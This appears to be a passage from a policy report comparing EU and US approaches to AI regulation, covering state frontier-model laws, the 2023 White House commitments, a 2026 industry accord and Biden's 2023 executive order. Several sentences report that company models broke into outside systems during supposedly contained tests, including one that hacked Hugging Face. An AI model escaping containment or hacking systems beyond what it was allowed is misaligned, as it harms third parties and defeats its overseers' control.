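American lawmakers also disagreed with the substance. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led an informal House group on AI, objected that anything above the low-risk category would need "a permission slip from the government". This overstates what the Act requires, since makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance and need no licence. He made a better point when he asked whether a company would have to repeat the process after retraining a model. McNerney thought the European approach left out other questions, such as whom to sue when an AI system causes harm. The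 EU has still not passed a specific law on this. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and MEPs were calling for its revival in October 2026, according to Soares in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026).

Schumer said after a meeting with company heads that the EU had moved too fast. Tudorache told Axios in response that it had moved "just in time", and predicted that American law would end up close to Europe's, though organised sector by sector. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general AI law. The EU's political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 did give members of both parties a renewed sense of urgency, according to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Europe's AI Act Draws Attention to Congress' Timeline for Action* (2023). Participants in a transatlantic exchange the following spring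 met Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and found a similar problem with data protection, where members of Congress supported a federal privacy standard but were unsure that a bill would pass (German Marshall Fund's *Tech Policy in Transition*).

### Hearings and subpoenas against EU digital law

Since 2025, House Republicans have used letters, delegations and hearings to oppose European rules. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, first wrote to European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. A month later he wrote to Commissioner Teresa Ribera about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest technology companies can treat competitors. Silicon UK reported that he asked her to brief his committee by 10 March 2025.

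Seven MEPs from the Parliament's internal market committee met Jordan in Washington that February, according to Agence Europe's *Several MEPs in Washington to defend European regulation in face of attacks*. They had come to look for areas of cooperation, but Eunews described the reception as unfriendly. Jordan later took a delegation to Europe and met Virkkunen. Kevin Kiley, another member of the delegation, said the DMA shifted wealth from the US to Europe and should be "front and center" in future negotiations (House Judiciary Committee).

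The Republican argument about speech depends on the tendency of large platforms to use one set of content rules worldwide. If European regulators press a platform to change its rules, the change also affects what Americans can post. In a July 2025 report, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) concluded that the DSA forces companies to "Censor Americans" and that regulators were targeting core political speech. The committee held a hearing on European law that September and another, called "Part II", on 4 February 2026. In its notice for the second hearing, the committee also alleged that the DMA and two EU laws on corporate sustainability target American companies and hurt innovation (House Judiciary Committee's *Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2026)).

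The committee's Democrats published a fact-check of the report on the day it came out, and the senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, later entered the fact-check into the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record. They argued that European governments have legitimate reasons to regulate illegal content. In *Desperate to Distract from Trump and Noem’s Assault on Americans’ Rights* (2026), the Democrats described the European laws as attempts to deal with child pornography, scams and other dangerous content. They said the February hearing was the committee's third on the subject, and that the committee had not called any official from the Department of Homeland Security to answer for the conduct of immigration agents.

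Most of that reply was about the Trump administration's own record on free speech, and it did little to answer the Republicans' most plausible point, that a European rule can change a platform's policy worldwide. The September hearing was no more informative about what the laws contain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* (2025).

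The dispute is not simply between Americans and Europeans. Päivi Räsänen, a member of the Finnish parliament, testified at the February hearing at the Republicans' invitation, and the French MEP Virginie Joron endorsed Jordan's campaign, as Brussels Signal reported in *Regulatory imperialism US pushback against EU tech laws finds backing in Brussels* (2025).

AI companies are now part of the investigation, although the notice for the February hearing does not mention the AI Act. In 2025 Jordan asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for records of the company's contacts with foreign regulators. In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, to remind them that the committee's subpoenas cover their communications with the Commission (House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026)).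 The companies had already handed over thousands of documents. The AI Office needs frank information from the same companies about risks and incidents, but they may write more cautiously if they expect Congress to read their letters.

### State laws compared with the EU's duties

While Congress debated, three states passed legislation on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the first US law to require independent safety audits. The table compares the three state measures with the EU's duties for general-purpose models, most of which apply only to models with systemic risk.

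| Subject | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | California and New York: above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Managing risk | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks | California and New York: large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
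| Testing | Providers must evaluate their models, including with simulated attacks | California: large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself; the Act does not require a yearly outside audit | Illinois: independent third-party audits |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office without undue delay | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: within 72 hours |
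| Protection against theft | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | California: the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased models |
| Copyright and training data | A copyright policy and a public summary of training data, for nearly all general-purpose models | Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires these |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

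The laws are most alike on incident reporting. A developer whose model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack may have to report it to the EU, California and, from January, New York. The three governments could agree on a single reporting form without changing any statute.

California and the EU differ more on what a developer has to achieve. California mainly requires a company to publish its safety plan and follow it, so a company that follows a weak plan can still be acting lawfully. The EU requires the company to reduce the risk, and the AI Office can order corrections if the company has not done enough. California also defines the danger more narrowly. Its "catastrophic" risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the EU, systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

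The EU's law and US state laws differ widely in which models they cover and how much they can fine companies. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. For a company with €100 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine is €3 billion, about a thousand times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

Illinois has gone further than the EU on outside audits, since the AI Act lets a provider do its own testing. The Code of Practice adds outside evaluation in some cases, but only for companies that sign it. Audit reports from Illinois could therefore help the AI Office, which otherwise relies heavily on what providers tell it.

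### The order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to stop states from setting their own AI rules. Its stated aim is to check the "most onerous and excessive laws" that could hold back innovation, as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to look for federal funds they could withhold. It also asked for a draft federal law that would override state rules.

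An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also did not stop states from legislating on AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still discourage smaller states, or persuade lawmakers to copy California's text rather than write something stricter.

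Contacts with Europe also continued. Just before the order came out, three state lawmakers travelled to Paris and Brussels with the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that promotes transatlantic cooperation. They were Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, and two Democrats, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. They met MEPs, members of the French parliament and Commission staff, and learned that many EU officials wanted to simplify their own rules. The German Marshall Fund recommends a regular dialogue that would include state legislators, with a shared database of audit results and policy experiments. This would cost little, and state lawmakers would bring experience of frontier AI laws that Congress does not yet have.

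### What the 2026 midterms change

When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach a vote and control subpoenas. Jordan will stay in Congress but lose the Judiciary Committee chair, as Echikson and Bologa note in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026), so the committee's campaign against the DSA will probably end or move elsewhere. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who drafted a federal AI bill with Obernolte, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

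The president keeps his veto and most of his power over trade and foreign policy. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats, according to CNAS, which is enough to run the chamber but short of the 60 votes that most bills need and the two-thirds majority that overrides a veto. An AI law therefore needs Republican support, and there is some. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It also quotes a governance expert who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. California, Illinois and the EU already require versions of these.

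European leaders responded cautiously. According to Uuk, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with Congress but warned that this would take time. Benifei, who now chairs the Parliament's delegation to the US, called for a fresh start with Congress. He had helped negotiate the AI Act and signed the 2023 letter, but his reported priorities were tariffs, Ukraine, the Middle East, raw materials and semiconductors (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’* (2026)). These topics will leave less time for AI at the next meetings.

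Analysts see the best prospects for cooperation in narrower subjects. Echikson and Bologa point to AI safety and to data centres, whose energy use has provoked opposition on both continents. The German Marshall Fund names child safety and "redlines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow, such as social scoring or attacks on critical infrastructure. On child safety, it suggests comparing age verification methods that protect privacy, the effects of chatbots on children's mental health, and ways to detect AI-generated abuse material.

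Child safety looks like the easiest place for the two legislatures to start cooperating. The newest ban in the AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the US both already deal with non-consensual intimate images. Trump's order also exempts state child-safety laws from the override it proposes. An agreement on child safety would not address the dispute over frontier models, but it could give the two legislatures some practice in writing compatible rules.

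Congress poses a greater threat to the state laws on frontier models than the order does, because both main federal drafts of 2026 would override state AI laws. If a federal law kept the duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and allow audits, the EU would deal with one national counterpart instead of several states. A weaker law could remove the American rules that most resemble the EU's.

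## Voluntary company commitments at the White House, 2023 and 2026

With no federal law on frontier models, the White House has twice asked the companies that build them to make public promises. Sixteen companies joined the commitments that the Biden administration first announced in July 2023, and six industry leaders signed a shorter accord with President Trump in September 2026. Neither text is legally binding or gives the public a reliable way to learn whether the companies keep their promises. Researchers who looked for evidence that companies had kept the 2023 commitments found it for about half of the average company's promises.

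### How a voluntary commitment works

A voluntary commitment of this kind is a short text that the White House and the companies agree on. Industry leaders accept it, usually at a public event, and the administration publishes it. The process can take as little as a few weeks because it doesn't require a vote in Congress or an agency rule. Each company then decides what the text requires and how much to spend on meeting it.

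The Biden administration brokered the 2023 list of commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that industry leaders drafted the 2026 principles, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump signed the accord with them, but its four steps are all tasks for the companies, so his signature did not commit the government to any action.

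The 2023 list had no system for monitoring compliance. The 2026 accord relies on each company's own staff, its board and an outside auditor to check compliance. A company that breaks its commitments faces no fine under either text, but it risks bad publicity, annoying the administration and strengthening the case for binding law. Trump expected commercial pressure to make companies comply. He said that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake", and that they would be "policing each other".

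The Trump administration had already relied on voluntary arrangements twice in 2026. In March technology companies made a pledge about the energy costs of data centres, but the government has no official tools to enforce it, according to E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal*. The June executive order set up a process for developers to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models with the government, Newsday reported.

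### Whether consumer protection law can reach a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used its power over deceptive claims against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could apply the same reasoning to a safety promise made at the White House. The agency would have to show that the company misled reasonable customers about something likely to affect their choices.

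Whether a commitment can be challenged would depend largely on its wording. If a company announces that an outside auditor has assessed its controls and no auditor has, the claim is false. The 2023 promise to advance AI safety research is so loosely worded that almost any research would satisfy it. Promises are also harder to challenge than statements of fact, because the company can reply that it meant the promise when it made it and later changed its plans.

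FTC enforcement is also slow. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises without paying a fine. It agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of frontier models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that he left out the FTC. The omission does not change the FTC's powers, but it suggests that Trump was thinking about criminals who use the models, not companies that break their promises.

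People harmed by a model can also sue without relying on any promise. OpenAI faces a class action in California under a state computer fraud law after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". For now, such lawsuits probably put more financial pressure on the companies than either White House text does.

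### From April to September 2023

At a meeting with his council of science and technology advisers on 4 April 2023, Biden said that companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he made his first widely quoted remark on the subject: "It remains to be seen. It could be" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023).

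On 4 May Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and delivered the same message about responsibility. The White House arranged a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. In June Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco.

Seven companies announced their commitments on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out eight promises in three groups.

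- Safety before release: the companies would test their systems, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would also share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers.
- Security: they would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff. They would also make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws.
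- Public trust: they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them. They would study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but he said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that managing the risks would also take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised further executive action, which came that October as an executive order.

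Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

The July version covered only generative models more powerful than any already released, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier, so it excluded the models people were using that summer. For the September group, the administration changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best. Without that change, a company such as Salesforce could have signed and never built a model that the commitments covered.

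The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed such a law. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 but left the commitments in place.

European involvement was limited. The administration consulted twenty governments on the commitments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but did not list the European Commission among those consulted. Washington had its own set of commitments only seven weeks after Vestager announced her plan for a joint code.

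### How many promises the companies kept

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024, and gave it a point only if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

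The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better.

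| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by deliberate attack | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is 17%, as in the study's abstract, or 23%, as in its detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir is counted as a zero in the abstract's figure but has a full score in the detailed table.

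The top score, for watermarking, is misleading because many companies got full marks without generating any audio or images. The eight that do generate them averaged 84%, which is still the best result. Companies seem to have done best on promises that also helped them sell products. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which is good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with AISI.

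Scores based on public evidence can be too low. A zero means the researchers found no proof, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so the true figure for security is probably higher than 23%, though it is hard to say by how much.

The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, since a company might have run the same tests without them. Its evidence stops at the end of 2024, before the release of any current frontier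 model.

An earlier MIT Technology Review assessment relied instead on the companies' own answers. The magazine contacted the original seven companies in 2024, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with that assessment. Both found more progress on watermarking than on letting outsiders report flaws.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The second set of promises came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. Trump invited industry leaders to the White House on 29 September, and that evening he posted the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on his social network, Truth Social.

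Six industry leaders signed it with him: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg. All their companies except xAI had also joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft did not sign, although it builds its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) pointed out.

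The text is less than 400 words long. Each company agrees to take four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Run "robust internal controls" during training and deployment. These should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop it from hacking other systems.
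2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the process and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Banks divide risk control in much the same way. Unlike the accord, though, banking has government supervisors who can demand to see the findings and order changes.

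The effect of the second step depends on how much power the team really has. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had staff who recognized a problem but lacked the power to make the company act. The accord addresses this weakness, but it lets each company decide how much power to give the team.

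Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning, and compared it to a constitution. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of voluntary principles that "sets forth expectations". Among the signatories, Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said they had in effect agreed to grade each other's homework.

Reports differ on how firm the plan for an oversight committee was. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, wrote that Trump suggested naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was only considering such a board and did not say who might sit on it. He also promised to name a new White House official for AI within days. It is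 unclear whether the committee was ever formed.

The debate since then has largely been about the third step. In November, Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, under a headline that called the gap a "giant loophole". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair. The accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence or set any qualifications. A company could hire an auditor that depends on it for much of its income and still argue that the promise had been kept.

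### The two texts side by side

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Who drafted it | The Biden administration brokered it | The industry leaders, according to Zuckerberg |
| The president's part | Biden announced it | Trump signed it |
| Length | Three pages | Under 400 words |
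| Content | Eight promises, from security testing to watermarks, bias and research | Four layers of control over dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking |
| Stage covered | Mainly before and after release | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help to test the models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on each system | A committee of the company's board |
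| Government oversight | None | A committee of about ten, proposed by Trump |
| Relation to law | Applies until regulation covers the same issues | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The 2026 accord is better suited than the 2023 testing promise to the danger that prompted it. The 2023 promise was about making products safe before public release, so a company whose model escaped from an internal test would not clearly have broken it. The accord also covers training and makes the board responsible, which gives directors a reason to ask questions.

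The accord's four steps also drop the 2023 commitments on watermarking, bias, privacy and the theft of model weights, which was the weakest area in the 2025 study. The loss of public reporting matters most. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments only because companies had published so much about their models. If the new auditors report only to boards, a similar study of the accord will have very little public information to use.

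Signing the accord does not affect a company's duties in Europe. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord's lack of legal force with the fines that the same companies risk under EU law. If a frontier model causes serious harm by hacking another company, the AI Act may require the provider to report it to the AI Office, while under the accord reports go only to the provider's own board.

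### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

Voluntary commitments can take much less time than legislation. The Biden administration published its list of commitments eleven weeks after its first meeting with the four company heads, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Because AI changes every few months, an early but imperfect commitment can be more useful than a good rule that arrives later.

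Voluntary commitments also let companies try different methods, so a government can learn which ones work before making any compulsory. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

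Voluntary commitments can also lead to law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. The federal record is poor. Biden wanted legislation to follow the 2023 commitments but did not get it, and Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. Commitments may even delay a law if they let politicians say the problem is under control.

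Critics most often object that the commitments are vague and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP. He added that an audit alone will not prevent hacking incidents, but thought companies could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

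The accord is also weak because it has no neutral enforcer. No agency is in charge, so the president is best placed to shame a company that breaks the accord, and his interests overlap with those of the signatories. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to election records cited by The Straits Times.

The critics have the stronger argument about the accord as it stands. The 2025 study found the lowest scores where the work was expensive and hard for outsiders to see, and most of the accord consists of that kind of work. But the accord could be improved without a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. If the six companies named their auditors and published a summary of the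 findings by then, customers, journalists and the FTC would at least have a specific claim to check.

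## The 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, taking the executive action he had promised alongside the voluntary commitments. Nearly all of the order was instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies was to report on their most powerful models, but this never went beyond a pilot survey and a proposed rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Some of the guidance that agencies wrote under it remains in use, and California and New York have put its main compute threshold into state law.

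### What the agencies had to do

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. Its eight principles cover, in order, safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. It assigns most tasks to a named agency, with a deadline counted from the day of signing. The table lists some of the tasks related to safety.

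| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | Department of Commerce | Require reports from developers of the most powerful models; propose reporting rules for cloud providers |
| 28 January 2024 (90 days), then yearly | Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure | Assess how AI could make power, water and other systems more vulnerable |
| 28 March 2024 (150 days) | Treasury | Publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance |
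| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Homeland Security | Work the NIST risk framework into guidelines for infrastructure operators |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Defense and Homeland Security | Finish pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | NIST | Write guidance on generative AI and on "red-teaming", which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses |
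| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | Department of Energy | Plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats |

The order's most forceful step, making parts of Homeland Security's guidelines for infrastructure operators compulsory, came late in its schedule. Officials had 240 days after the department finished the guidelines to begin this step. Even if every agency met its deadline, that period ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

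The order's definition of "agency" also excludes independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

### The few parts that reached companies

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. Apart from the reporting duty, the order would have affected companies mainly in two ways.

The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. In biology, the government used its funding instead of its legal powers. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

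### The reporting duty, step by step

The order directed the secretary of commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make certain companies report "on an ongoing basis". Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It is best known for letting the president require factories to fill government orders first, but it also lets the government demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

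The duty covered any company developing, or showing that it intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, since a user might get around them.

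A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. Until Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the order therefore used amounts of computation as a stand-in:

- more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model of any kind;
- more than 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

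A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the job would take about a month. The owner of such a cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not anyone was training a model on it.

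Developers of a covered model had to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST finished that guidance, they had to report any red-team tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

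The order gave the government information about upcoming AI models, but it did not require companies to pass any test or let the Commerce Department delay a release, however bad the test results were. The government would have needed some other legal authority to respond.

Commerce began with a pilot survey. On 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on relevant activities planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and it never published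 the answers to the pilot survey.

The order set its main threshold for future models. GPT-4, the most capable public model when Biden signed the order, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. No model released before the revocation is known to have passed the threshold. The reporting duty also applied to companies planning larger models, but the revocation ended it just as such models were about to appear.

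### How many of the tasks agencies completed

The most careful independent count of the order's requirements is *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two partner groups at Stanford. It divided the order into 150 distinct requirements and recorded each one's deadline, whether the task was one-time or continuing, and whether the agency had to consult or report to the public. The researchers then looked for public evidence that the agency had completed each task.

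At the 90-day mark, the White House listed 29 completed actions. Stanford HAI (2024) checked the 21 requirements due by then and could verify that 11 were fully implemented and eight were in progress. Stanford HAI later checked 69 requirements, confirming that 49 (71%) were complete and finding another 11 in progress. It could not find conclusive evidence that agencies had carried out the remaining nine.

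These figures may be too low, since an agency can finish a task without announcing it, and few agencies published clear updates. Some actions on the White House's lists also did not match any requirement in the order, so the White House and Stanford were counting different things.

Axios (2024) reported the administration's claim that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions by the order's first anniversary, all on schedule. No independent count covers that whole period, because the Stanford team last updated its assessments in June 2024. Still, the rate of about 70% that outsiders could confirm is high for an order this size. The evidence supports the claim that agencies did most of what Biden asked, but it does not show that they met every deadline.

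Agencies usually completed a task by producing a document. In July 2024, for example, NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI, and AISI released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In another report that month, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download and recommended that the government monitor them for risks. Agencies can do this kind of work quickly because it isn't binding, but the reporting rule took much longer.

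### The objections at the time

Many critics objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. In March 2024, Republicans on a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics usually argued that Congress had passed the act to secure supplies for national defence, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise commercial software in peacetime.

Critics who made this complaint often confused two different powers. The government's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act does not depend on a national emergency, and Commerce had long used it to survey industries about their supply chains. The order did rely on emergency powers for its provisions on cloud providers. Those provisions invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and an emergency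 over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

Defenders of the reporting duty could also argue that filing a report is very different from needing a licence. That argument is good for a single survey but weaker for quarterly reports with no end date, which look more like permanent regulation than a check on the defence industry. No court ruled on the question before the revocation made it moot.

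The worry that reporting would burden small firms was also largely misplaced for general models. The threshold was about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had cost more than $100 million. A company with that much to spend on training could easily afford to file quarterly reports. Critics could reply that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies. The order let Commerce update the thresholds but did not require it to raise them.

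The objection was stronger in biology, where the threshold was a thousand times lower. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold. The duty, which most people discussed in terms of OpenAI and Google, therefore also applied to a young company with a small staff. The biological threshold was lower because a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size, but the order made no allowance for the size of the developer.

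The most serious objection to the order was that Congress had never voted for its measures. Biden did not really dispute this, and had said in July 2023 that managing the risks of AI would take new laws. His administration argued that someone had to start managing them. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it held back innovation.

Axios suggested in July 2024 that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already completed most of the tasks it set. Three months later Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it "won't make sense to throw those specs away", whoever won the election.

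### Revocation and the replacement order

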